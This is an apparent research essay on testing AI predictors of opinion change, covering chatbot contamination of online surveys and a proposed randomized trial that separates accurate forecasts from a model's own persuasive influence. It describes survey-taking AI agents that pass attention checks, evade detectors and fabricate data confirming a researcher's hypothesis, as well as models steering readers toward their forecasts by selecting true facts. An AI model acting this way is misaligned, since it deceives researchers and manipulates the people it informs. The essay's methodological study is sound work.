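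Training on experiments may help more directly, because experiments record how people respond to new information. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model trained on individual people's responses in experiments. In new studies, its predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real distribution than its base model's prediction was.

Models trained on actual deliberations have so far been tested on easier tasks than predicting opinion change. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained simulated speakers on recordings of court hearings, school boards and city councils. Human judges often couldn't tell excerpts of the simulated meetings from real ones. Realistic discussion is a poor guide to whether a model predicts opinion change accurately, because in the simulations by Jang and colleagues, groups in which no agent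 changed its mind scored about as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which nearly half the agents did.

Jarrett and colleagues came closer by training models on 1,332 consensus-finding exercises and testing them on new questions and new people. Each model read a person's opinion and a draft group statement, then wrote the critique that person might have written. Replacing every real critique with one from a trained model hardly changed the group's predicted agreement with the revised statement, whereas using critiques from untrained models clearly lowered it. However, another language model supplied the agreement scores, and Jarrett and colleagues say human ratings would be a firmer test.

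Their data also come from sessions with an AI mediator, an early form of the Habermas Machine. Participants wrote their critiques after reading its draft, so a model trained on these critiques learns how people respond to machine-written statements. It could predict those responses very well but still do badly at predicting the responses of a panel like Shin-Kori's.

Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, want simulations to support human deliberation rather than replace it. They suggest checking whether simulated groups and individuals change their views as real ones do, for instance whether opinions shift most among those who learn most. No published study appears to have run such a check on interview-based agents or on models trained on deliberations. Neither of the two poll studies tried the simpler method of giving a model the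 first survey's results and the briefing, then asking it directly for the final figure.

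## Survey samples already exposed to language models

The Shin-Kori and America in One Room panels answered before ChatGPT existed. To test a predictor on a new policy, researchers have to recruit people now, and many would use an online panel, a company's pool of paid survey-takers. Many of these people already use chatbots, sometimes to fill in the survey itself. Contamination occurs when the validation sample or its comparison group is exposed to language-model output that the study did not assign. It can make a predictor look more accurate than it is and its briefing look less influential.

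### How model output gets into a sample

Contamination comes in at least four kinds:

- A participant asks a chatbot to write an answer and pastes it into the survey.
- An AI agent, a model that can operate a web browser, completes the whole survey while its owner collects the fee.
- A participant asks a chatbot about the policy while reflecting, then gives an answer of their own.
- Chatbots or AI search summaries influenced the participant's views before the study began.

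Pasted answers and automated respondents replace a person's answer with a model's. Consulting a model, or having been exposed to one earlier, instead changes what the person thinks, so it leaves almost no trace in the data.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can behave differently if they merely suspect AI is involved. Someone who thinks their discussion partner is a chatbot may trust them less or disclose less, which would matter in an online deliberation.

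### Automated respondents

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how common AI agents are among survey respondents. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people. These tests looked for signs such as inhuman typing patterns or obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

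| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% |

If the tests wrongly flag 2.4% of real people and catch every agent, about 4% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are agents. With only 200 respondents, Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some failures may also come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. MTurk stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, so its figure is mainly a reason for caution about data that researchers have already collected there.

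Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports lower figures from an April 2026 preprint. A detector built by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected scripted bots rather than language models. Prolific paid for the study, and outside researchers can't check its detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings. Still, both studies suggest that the choice of panel makes a large difference.

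Agents can do much better than those bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that kept up an assigned persona, remembered its earlier answers and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it. If such an agent guessed that the researcher expects informed people to back a policy, it could answer in favor of that policy.

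Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound and fits the low rates on the better panels.

Cost also currently deters people from using agents to earn survey fees. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all five tests built an agent that four of the tests never caught. Nobody tried it against the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA. The agent cost $6.23 to run for each survey, and participants earned $1. That cost would not deter someone who wants a particular result. An interest group could buy 100 favourable answers for about $600.

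### Pasted answers and written reflections

Using a chatbot for written answers is probably much more common than having AI complete the whole survey. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. They then blocked pasting and added other safeguards for the main study. An earlier version of their paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), reports that 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste.

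A pasted survey answer doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, since people also copy from other online sources. *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* found that in four surveys, 18% to 35% of participants gave answers that were at least half copied from online sources. Early estimates of chatbot use came from studies of crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. Rilla and colleagues cite one in which up to 24% used a model after researchers had asked them not to. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the tools and people's habits have changed.

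Pasted text may not express the participant's own view. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it to write much of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would rise to about 34%.

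The heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion may have been more likely to do so, which could explain some of the increase. GPT-4o also judged whether each essay was neutral. People who used the model lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without it.

The objection about self-selection doesn't apply to another part of the study. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, written by students in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction, which on this topic was towards support. Sometimes a model changed an essay's conclusion when told only to correct the grammar.

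This is a serious problem for studies that score a predictor against written reflections. Suppose 60% of participants favour a policy, 20% oppose it and 20% are neutral. If they all have a chatbot write their reflections, the neutral share rises by 68.9%, to about 34%. If support and opposition shrink proportionally, only about 50% of the texts will support the policy. A predictor that forecast 50% would look right, although nobody had changed their mind. If the same model also classifies the texts, its standard for neutrality affects both the texts and the scoring.

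The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Researchers who studied AI-written survey answers warn that chatbots' answers are so positive that a workplace survey on diversity could give a false impression of acceptance, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Researchers can reduce the bias by asking for a numerical rating as well as a written reflection, and scoring only the rating. They can also show participants the classification of each reflection and let them correct it.

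### How consultation hides an influence effect

In the worked example at the start, 63% of people endorsed a policy after the predictor's briefing and 52% after a human-authored control briefing, an influence effect of 11 points. Now suppose that 40% of the comparison group ask a similar model about the policy, and that this has the same effect on them as the predictor's briefing. Endorsement in the comparison group rises to

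$$0.6 \times 52 + 0.4 \times 63 = 56.4\%.$$

The measured effect is only 6.6 points. The 64% forecast also differs from the comparison group's answer by 7.6 points instead of 12. Contamination has therefore made the briefing look less influential and the forecast look more accurate.

If $\delta$ is the true influence effect, $c$ the share of the comparison group who consult a model, and $D$ the observed difference, then

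$$D = (1-c)\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = \frac{D}{1-c}.$$

With a record of who consulted a model, researchers can divide 6.6 by 0.6 and recover the 11 points. This depends on several assumptions:

- Consulting a model moves people as far as reading the predictor's briefing would. If it moves them half as far, the study observes 8.8 points, and the correction gives 14.7.
- People who have read the predictor's briefing don't move any further if they also consult a model. If 40% of them do and gain another 5 points, the observed effect is 8.6.
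- The record is accurate. If 40% consult a model but only 25% admit it, the corrected estimate is 8.8 instead of 11.
- Participants don't influence one another. In a small-group discussion, one person who has asked a chatbot can pass on its arguments to everyone else.

People who consult a model may differ from those who don't, so the corrected figure strictly applies only to those who wouldn't have consulted one on their own, because only their exposure depended on which briefing they got.

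Simply dropping everyone who consulted a model from the comparison group would be a mistake. Suppose that without any chatbot, 58% of the people who tend to consult one would endorse the policy, as would 48% of the others, for an overall average of 52%. Dropping the people who consult chatbots lowers the comparison figure to 48% and raises the apparent effect to 15 points, because the study is now comparing different kinds of people.

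The correction also magnifies chance error. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points on the observed 6.6 points and about 7 on the corrected 11. Restoring the original precision would take nearly three times as many participants.

Automated respondents can have a similar effect. If they make up 40% of both groups and endorse the policy 64% of the time whatever they read, the observed effect is again 6.6 points. If they make up 4%, close to the estimate for Prolific, the observed effect is 10.6 points, so the error is much smaller. If they run on the same model as the predictor, some of the responses used to test that model's predictions come from the model itself.

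### Views formed before the study

According to Abdulhai and colleagues, over a billion people use language models each week. But that figure doesn't show how many of them have asked about a particular policy, or whether they remember the answer. Someone may use a chatbot every day for spreadsheets and never discuss politics with it.

Surveys of AI use can draw on the same kind of sample. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, for example, used an opt-in internet survey from spring 2025 that recruited through commercial panels. Such a sample includes only people who are online and willing to fill in surveys, so it may overstate the public's exposure to language models. A validation study would do better to ask its own participants, before they see a briefing, whether they have used a language model to learn about the policy in question.

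If earlier exposure has already moved everyone from 52% to 56%, and the predictor's briefing moves its readers to 63%, the study finds an effect of 7 points. That correctly estimates what one more briefing does to this population, but it leaves out the 4 points that models had already added. The formula for consultation can't recover those 4 points, because both groups arrived with the same exposure.

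Comparing chatbot users with non-users doesn't solve this either, since the two groups also differ in age, education and interests. But single conversations may matter less than one would expect from the number of users. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect had faded after about ten months. Repeated exposure to the same arguments could have a more lasting effect.

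### Remedies and their costs

In-person supervision is the best protection against pasted and automated answers. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes worries about AI respondents as "virtually nonexistent" in face-to-face interviews for two long-running American surveys. Rilla and colleagues recommend supervised video calls as another option but note that the calls take far more staff time.

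Organizers can stop participants from consulting chatbots only while supervising them. In a deliberative poll, participants get the briefing before they travel and have their phones in the evenings. A closed two-hour session would keep chatbots out but leave less time to reflect. It would also exclude people who can't travel or get time off, and those people may have different views on issues such as childcare or transport.

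Strict identity checks have a similar drawback. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn that the people most likely to refuse biometric identification include undocumented workers and political minorities, groups that online recruitment was especially useful for reaching.

Keystroke and paste logs are much cheaper. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, typing patterns alone flagged all of the agents that ran on simple instructions and none of the 211 people. But a log won't show that someone asked a chatbot on their phone and then typed their own answer, and a rating question involves hardly any typing. Weaker checks can also miss a lot of fraud; in a statewide survey analysed in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, the two best methods together missed about a quarter of the fraudulent responses.

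Researchers need to know about private consultation and earlier reading to make the correction, and exposure questions are the only practical way to find out. Participants have a reason to lie if they think admitting use will lose them their fee, so the questions should come after the final rating, with a promise that the answers won't affect payment. Researchers should ask which system each person used and what they asked it, because asking for help with a difficult word differs from asking which side is right. Forbidding chatbots reduces their use but may also make people less willing to admit it.

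Archived answers from before ChatGPT's release avoid this exposure, but they go out of date and a predictor may have memorized them. Researchers also cannot give those participants a new briefing.

Researchers could instead recruit people who rarely use chatbots. Such a sample would probably be older and less online than the public, and weighting it by age and education can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as distrust of technology companies. It also becomes less typical as AI use spreads. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) asks when AI use should count as part of how people normally respond rather than as contamination. If most people come to think about policy with a chatbot's help, a sample that never uses one will be a poor guide to how the public reflects, but researchers will still need it to find out how much chatbots have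 changed everyone else's views.

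## A trial that separates accurate prediction from influence

Keeping chatbots away from participants doesn't help much if researchers give them a briefing that the predictor wrote. To find out how much of a correct prediction is due to that briefing, researchers have to give other people something else to read. Nobody appears to have run the full trial described here, but most of its parts have precedents in medicine, machine learning and deliberative polling. The results used here are invented and extend the example of a predictor that forecasts 64% endorsement.

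### Five groups and a sealed forecast

Before anyone reads a briefing, the researchers deposit the 64% forecast with an outside party, together with the exact version of the model that made it. They also collect a separate forecast for each group in the trial. Suppose the predictor forecasts 53% for people who read a human-written briefing and 63% for people who read its own. Both forecasts may prove accurate, and the 10-point difference records the predicted influence of its briefing before the trial starts.

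Participants answer a first questionnaire, and a computer then randomly assigns each to one of five groups. Every group gets the same amount of time.

| Group | What people do | Endorse the policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | Read about an unrelated subject | 48% |
| Human-authored control briefing | Read a text that people wrote and checked | 52% |
| Predictor's briefing | Read a text by the model under test | 63% |
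| Another developer's briefing | Read a text by a different company's model | 61% |
| Free search | Look the policy up in independent sources | See below |

These percentages are for people who haven't seen the forecast. In each group, the computer also picks half the participants at random to see it just before their final answer. Crossing this factor with the groups gives ten combinations. The forecasts that aren't shown serve the same purpose as the unread answers of a counterfactual oracle.

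Hold-out sets serve a similar purpose in medicine. A model retrained on patients whom its own risk scores helped to protect will underestimate the risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses withholding scores from a set of patients so that developers can retrain the model without this bias.

Suppose that among people who read the control briefing, 56% endorse the policy if they also see the forecast and 52% endorse it if they don't. The forecast then adds 4 percentage points. It may add less among people who read the predictor's briefing, because many of those it could have swayed already agree. The researchers therefore can't assume that the combined effect of the forecast and the briefing equals the sum of their separate effects.

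The trial should keep everyone in the group that the computer chose for them, even those who don't open their briefing. People who skip a briefing probably care less about the policy than people who read it, so they shouldn't be counted as extra members of the no-briefing group. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) similarly warns that patients who weren't prescribed aspirin are no substitute for patients without a risk score, since doctors also prescribe aspirin without a score.

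### What the percentages measure

The trial produces two main estimates. The control error is the gap between the forecast and endorsement after the human briefing, $64 - 52 = 12$ points. The influence effect is $63 - 52 = 11$ points, as before.

A forecaster who assumed that briefings change nothing would have predicted 48% and missed the control readers' answer by only 4 points. By this standard, the predictor's 64% was less accurate than assuming no change. The separate forecasts show whether this comparison is fair. If the predictor forecast 53% for control readers, it predicted their answer accurately, and the 64% came from treating "reflection" as reading a briefing like its own.

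Compared with the no-briefing group, the human briefing raised endorsement by 4 points and the predictor's briefing raised it by 15. Without the human briefing for comparison, a researcher would probably attribute all 15 points to the predictor, although some of that rise may come from basic facts that any competent briefing would contain.

A forecast can be accurate for both groups of readers only if the two briefings lead to the same level of endorsement. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a related result about medical models. A model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. In a test of reflective endorsement, that is the best possible result, because the predictor's briefing led to the same level of endorsement as the control briefing would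 have.

Researchers should compare levels of endorsement, not just how far people moved, because two briefings could move people equally far in opposite directions. In Li and colleagues' trial of AI-guided self-reflection, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with written questions and 0.79 with neither. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people. The more important result is that they found no difference in the direction of change either.

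A statistically insignificant difference also doesn't show that a briefing is harmless. A better approach is to set a limit in advance, say 5 points, and call a briefing's influence small only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within it. With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the observed difference would have to be 1.5 points or less.

### Independent sources

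The group that reads another developer's briefing is there to measure how much of the 11-point effect is specific to the predictor. It isn't a second control, because Hewitt and colleagues found that models from different companies influence people in much the same way. The estimate for the predictor-specific part is 2 points, but the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably.

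The free-search group is a better check on the control briefing because it doesn't depend on one team's selection of facts. If 53% of free searchers endorse the policy, the control briefing's 52% is less likely to be a result of which facts the team chose. If 60% do, the team may have missed something that ordinary people find easily, or the searchers may have read material that came from a model.

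A source is independent of the predictor if no language model wrote it or supplied its arguments. Sources must also be independent of one another to count as separate evidence, so ten news stories that rewrite the same press release count as one source.

The open web no longer meets the first condition, because search pages carry AI summaries and many sites publish AI-written text. Researchers could instead build a closed library of official statistics, legislative research papers, newspaper archives and submissions from campaigners on both sides. If the policy is old enough, they can use documents from before November 2022, and they can require evidence that a person wrote any newer ones. The library's search tool should match words without summarizing and log what each person opens.

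Someone still has to choose what goes into the library, although choosing 500 documents leaves the reader more choice than choosing 15 facts. People may also stop searching as soon as they find something they agree with. The free-search result therefore shows what people find for themselves in the time available, which may be less than an informed person would want to know.

### Giving the writer a different target

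An influence effect of 11 points doesn't show whether the model could have led readers to a different figure. To test this, researchers can add a reversed-target arm with two more groups. The same model writes the briefings for both groups, but its instructions state an expected result of either 64% or 40%, chosen at random. The instructions are otherwise identical, and readers never see the figure.

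Suppose 63% of readers endorse the policy when the writer's target was 64%, and 41% do when it was 40%. The slope is

$$\frac{63 - 41}{64 - 40} = \frac{22}{24} \approx 0.92.$$

A slope of 0 would mean that the target had no effect on endorsement, and a slope of 1 would mean that endorsement rose one point for each point the target rose. With 1,570 people in each group, the slope's margin of error is about 0.14.

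With a slope this high, a forecast of 40% would have passed the usual test as easily as the forecast of 64%, since each misses its own readers' answers by 1 point. But the result shows only that the model can steer readers when given a target, not that it does so by default. The briefing in the main trial had no stated target and may have raised endorsement for another reason, such as containing more facts.

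A slope near 0 wouldn't rule out influence either. If the model's briefings always favour the policy, 63% of readers might endorse it whatever the target, and the influence effect would still be 11 points.

The wording of the instruction also matters. A model told that only 40% of informed people back a policy may reasonably look for objections that would explain the figure. It would then be using the figure as evidence about the policy rather than trying to make it come true. Researchers could compare an instruction that calls 40% the expected result with one that calls it the goal.

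A test closer to ordinary use would leave out the invented target. The model would write some briefings in the same session as its forecast and others in a fresh session, without the forecast in its context. If readers of the same-session briefings end up closer to the forecast, having the forecast available affects how the model writes. Fresh sessions are the better choice for the main trial, though the model may still arrive at the same forecast in them.

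The reversed-target groups raise an ethical problem because some participants read a text that may be deliberately slanted. The researchers should give these participants the other briefings afterwards. But if the researchers do this on the same day, they can't measure how long the text's influence lasts.

### Why the forecast has to vary at random

Researchers usually can't estimate a forecast's effect from existing data without random assignment. A single forecast for the whole population gives them nothing to compare, because everyone sees the same number. Forecasts tailored to different kinds of people vary, but that variation usually doesn't help.

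Suppose a predictor tells city residents that 70% of people like them endorse the policy, and tells rural residents that 50% do. Afterwards, 69% of the city residents and 51% of the rural residents endorse it. Perhaps the forecasts had no effect. Or perhaps every extra 10 points in the forecast adds 3 points of support, and if everyone had seen a forecast of 60%, the results would have been 66% and 54%. Both explanations fit the data exactly, and recruiting more people wouldn't show which is right.

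Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this is a general problem. Let $X$ stand for a person's features, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction about them and $Y$ for the outcome. The researchers want to know

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, \operatorname{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if someone set their prediction to $\hat{y}$. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, $\hat{Y} = f(X)$, the data contain only one prediction for each kind of person. The effect of the prediction is then not identifiable in general, meaning that even unlimited data can't separate it from the effect of the features.

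Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which researchers can separate the effects:

- The predictions are partly random. If some city residents see 70% and others see 60%, researchers can compare similar people who saw different forecasts. In simulations based on census data, even a little randomness was enough when there were plenty of data. The conclusions cover only the range of forecasts that people might have seen.
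- The predictor is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcome. Suppose support would rise with age in a straight line, but the forecast follows a curve. Any matching curve in the answers must then come from the forecast. This works only if researchers are right about the straight line.
- The predictions come in categories. If the predictor shows "most people like you agree" above some cut-off, people just above and just below it are nearly alike but see different messages. A jump in endorsement at the cut-off reveals the message's effect there. To extend this to everyone else, researchers have to assume that the message's effect doesn't depend on a person's features.

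In every case, researchers need a record of which prediction each person got, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that datasets rarely include one. Even with a good record, using it can make a model less accurate. In their simulation where none of the three conditions held, a model that used the recorded predictions did worse under a new predictor than one that ignored them.

Random assignment is the safest option because it requires no assumption about lines or cut-offs. But the theory covers only the effect of the prediction itself, so the trial has to randomize the briefing as well as the prediction. The theory also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's answer. That assumption fails if participants talk to each other.

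R. S. Kim's essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026) examines the psychological version of this problem. Suppose an AI infers that someone is anxious and changes how it talks to them, and the person later describes themselves as anxious. Kim recommends separating inference, disclosure and use. Researchers can have the AI make an inference without showing it, show the inference without acting on it, or let the inference determine what happens next. These correspond roughly to the endorsement trial's sealed forecast, displayed forecast and briefings written with a target.

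Kim also argues that a clinician who has already seen the AI's classification can't give an independent assessment. Likewise, nobody who knows the forecast should classify participants' written reflections. Kim's essay is a proposal without data, so it supports the logic of the design but doesn't show how large these effects are.

### How many people the trial needs

For a yes-or-no question with opinion near an even split, the number of people needed in each group is

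$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 5 points, $d = 0.05$ and $n$ is about 1,570. For the 11-point influence effect, about 320 would be enough.

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) is the closest precedent for randomizing predictions to detect their effect. Its method assigns each case a prediction of yes or no by coin toss, regardless of the case's features, and then checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The paper's formula gives a minimum of about 766 cases per group to tell 50% from 55%. But with 766, the expected result is at the threshold of significance, so the test would miss a real difference that size about half the time. An 80% chance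 of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also assume that a prediction affects everyone the same way. If showing the forecast made some people support the policy and just as many oppose it, comparing averages would show no effect. Researchers can use the first questionnaire to check initial supporters and opponents separately, though each check needs more people.

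The ten combinations and two reversed-target groups, with 1,570 people each, come to 18,840 participants. If people's answers to the first questionnaire account for half the variation in their final ones, adjusting for them halves the number to 9,420. A drawback of this questionnaire is that some people may stick to their first answers just to be consistent.

An online study of that size is feasible, since the 2025 persuasion experiments recruited more than 42,000 people. A smaller version could drop the other developer's briefing and show the forecast only to people who read the control or the predictor's briefing. Shrinking the groups is riskier. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared human and AI partners in live discussion and in writing, with 50 people in each of the four groups. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points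 or more on a yes-or-no question, though a rating scale would be more sensitive.

### Writing the control briefing

The 12-point control error and the 11-point influence effect both depend on the human briefing, so a poor one would spoil both.

The first requirement is that people write the text themselves, not just edit an AI draft. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and a model turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most were small. Professional writers would probably edit more, but they might still keep the model's choice of arguments.

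The authors should therefore start from a blank page, in software that saves every version, and list the source of each claim. They should also declare any use of AI, including summaries they read on search pages. These records can't rule out a private conversation with a chatbot, so cautious researchers would supervise the authors while they work.

Opposing authors reduce the risk of one-sided omissions. One team writes the case for the policy and another writes the case against it, and each then replies to the other's draft. A team that wants to win has a good reason to include an objection that a neutral author might overlook. But if both teams ignore a third option, such as a cheaper policy, readers won't hear about it.

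Opposed teams also need equal space. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes discussions between a person and two models, with each model arguing for one of two statements. The researchers limited every contribution to 50 words, partly to keep the arguments comparable in length.

A panel whose members have differing interests should then review the result. The best model is a deliberative poll in Tanzania, described in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020). Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script of an informational video and approved it.

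In the endorsement trial, the panel should read all the briefings without knowing who wrote them. It can correct the control briefing, but it should only note its objections to the predictor's briefing, because corrections would change the text being tested. If the objections are serious, the researchers can give a corrected copy to an additional group and measure how much of the influence effect disappears.

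Participants shouldn't know who wrote their briefing either. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. Naming the author could therefore affect who stays in the trial and how they read the briefing. Researchers can tell everyone at the start that AI may have written some of the material, and reveal at the end who wrote each briefing.

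Matching the briefings for length and number of claims makes the comparison easier to interpret, but it no longer measures the predictor's full influence in practice. If the predictor usually writes 40 claims where human authors write 15, the extra claims are part of that influence. The main comparison should therefore use the briefings as written, and a further group can read a version that the predictor wrote to the control's length with 15 claims. If 58% of that group endorse the policy, 6 of the 11 points remain after matching, and the extra volume accounts for the other 5. The claims in the matched briefings may still differ in strength.

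Researchers also need several briefings from each source, because a single briefing may be unusually persuasive. Suppose briefings by different human teams typically lead to results 3 points above or below their average, and the predictor's briefings vary as much. With one briefing from each source, the choice of briefing alone gives the estimated influence effect a margin of error of about 8 points, however many people read them. With eight from each source, the margin falls to about 3 points. The same 1,570 readers can be split among the briefings, so the main extra cost is paying more human authors.

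### Reading without discussion

Participants in this trial read alone, but people may need discussion to reach a considered view. Two experiments within deliberative polls separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the information.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), studied 133 residents of the New Haven area who spent a weekend in 2002 discussing the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received briefing materials on both issues beforehand. Half the groups discussed revenue sharing first and the other half discussed the airport first. The organisers polled everyone between the two discussions.

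On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had discussed revenue sharing moved 0.31 points from local control towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Those who had received the materials but not yet discussed the issue moved by −0.01. When they discussed it later, they moved 0.32. On the airport, opinion shifted by 0.17 among people who had discussed it and 0.09 among people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport, which the local newspaper had covered in 74 articles the previous year, compared with seven on revenue sharing.

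The Tanzanian experiment was larger and had a proper information-only group. Sandefur and colleagues polled about 2,000 people on how to use the country's natural gas. They invited 702 of them to watch the half-hour video, and 401 of those 702 to also attend a two-day event with small-group discussions and questions to experts. In the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results*, 62% of the control group preferred selling the gas to using it for cheap electricity, compared with 65% of people who only watched the video and 76% of those who also deliberated. The video alone increased knowledge but had no significant effect on opinion in any of the five policy areas.

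In the AI experiments, by contrast, a 200-word message moved people by 6 points or more. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the Tanzanian follow-up took place weeks later and the AI experiments usually measured opinion immediately. It may also be partly due to balance, since the AI messages argued for one side.

In the endorsement trial, the 52% may therefore be lower than the share of control readers who would endorse the policy after discussion. If some of the control readers also discuss the policy and 60% of them then endorse it, while 65% of the predictor's readers do so after their own discussions, the control error shrinks from 12 points to 4 and the influence effect from 11 to 5. Discussion could also increase the influence effect if readers of the predictor's briefing reinforce one another, so the researchers would need to test it.

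Each discussion should include only people who had the same type of briefing, or arguments will spread between the groups the trial compares. Discussion also increases the number of people needed, from 1,570 to about 2,280 with discussion groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers. The correlation may be smaller, since Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that discussion groups drifted towards the views of their initial majority or their facilitator.

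### What the trial leaves open

The trial can't determine whether 52% or 63% is closer to what people would endorse on ideal reflection, but researchers can investigate the gap by giving another group the control briefing plus the arguments that appear only in the predictor's briefing. If endorsement in that group rises to 61%, those arguments explain most of the effect. Adding a group can't settle whether the arguments ought to persuade people.

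An influence effect for one policy may also be weak evidence of the effect for another, and effects in opposite directions would cancel out in an average. A developer who claims that a predictor works in general would need to test many policies and report the size of each effect. The trial cannot measure the influence of earlier exposure to chatbots, because both groups had it.

Finally, the trial measures only a sample, but a published result may affect everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that in the worst case, a sample fulfils a prediction while the wider population defies it. For example, agreement might reach 63% among readers of the predictor's briefing, while a public that hears only "AI predicts you will agree" turns against the policy. To measure that reaction, researchers would have to publish the forecast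 in randomly chosen regions and not in others.

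## How far true statements alone can steer a reader

The panel that reviews the briefings in such a trial could find every sentence of the predictor's text true, and the trial could still show an influence effect of 11 points. This is possible because a writer limited to true statements can choose which ones to include. In the search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries drawn from the same twelve results left readers about 15 points apart. Economists have worked out how far this kind of selection can sway readers and when readers can protect themselves.

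### Seven facts out of ten

Suppose a reader starts out thinking a policy has a 50% chance of working. Ten equally strong facts bear on the question, five for and five against. They are easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reader's probability that the policy will work. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Each favourable fact adds 0.4, and each unfavourable one subtracts 0.4. A favourable fact is about 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the policy works as if it doesn't, so on its own it takes the reader from 50% to about 60%.

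After reading $f$ facts for and $a$ against, the reader believes the policy will work with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4(f-a)}}.$$

| Facts in the briefing | Log-odds | Reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0 | 50% |
| Five for, two against | 1.2 | 77% |
| Five for, none against | 2.0 | 88% |
| Two for, five against | −1.2 | 23% |

Leaving out three of the five objections moves the reader 27 points, yet the briefing with the remaining two doesn't look like propaganda. The writer can put this reader at any of eleven levels between 12% and 88% by choosing what to omit. A writer who already has a forecast can therefore probably find a truthful briefing that brings the reader close to it.

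The calculation assumes that the reader treats the facts as if nobody had picked them for the side they support. It also assumes that the facts are independent, so five reports of the same study would count as one fact.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's motives

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) drop the first assumption. Their reader updates her beliefs perfectly and knows exactly what the other side wants. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

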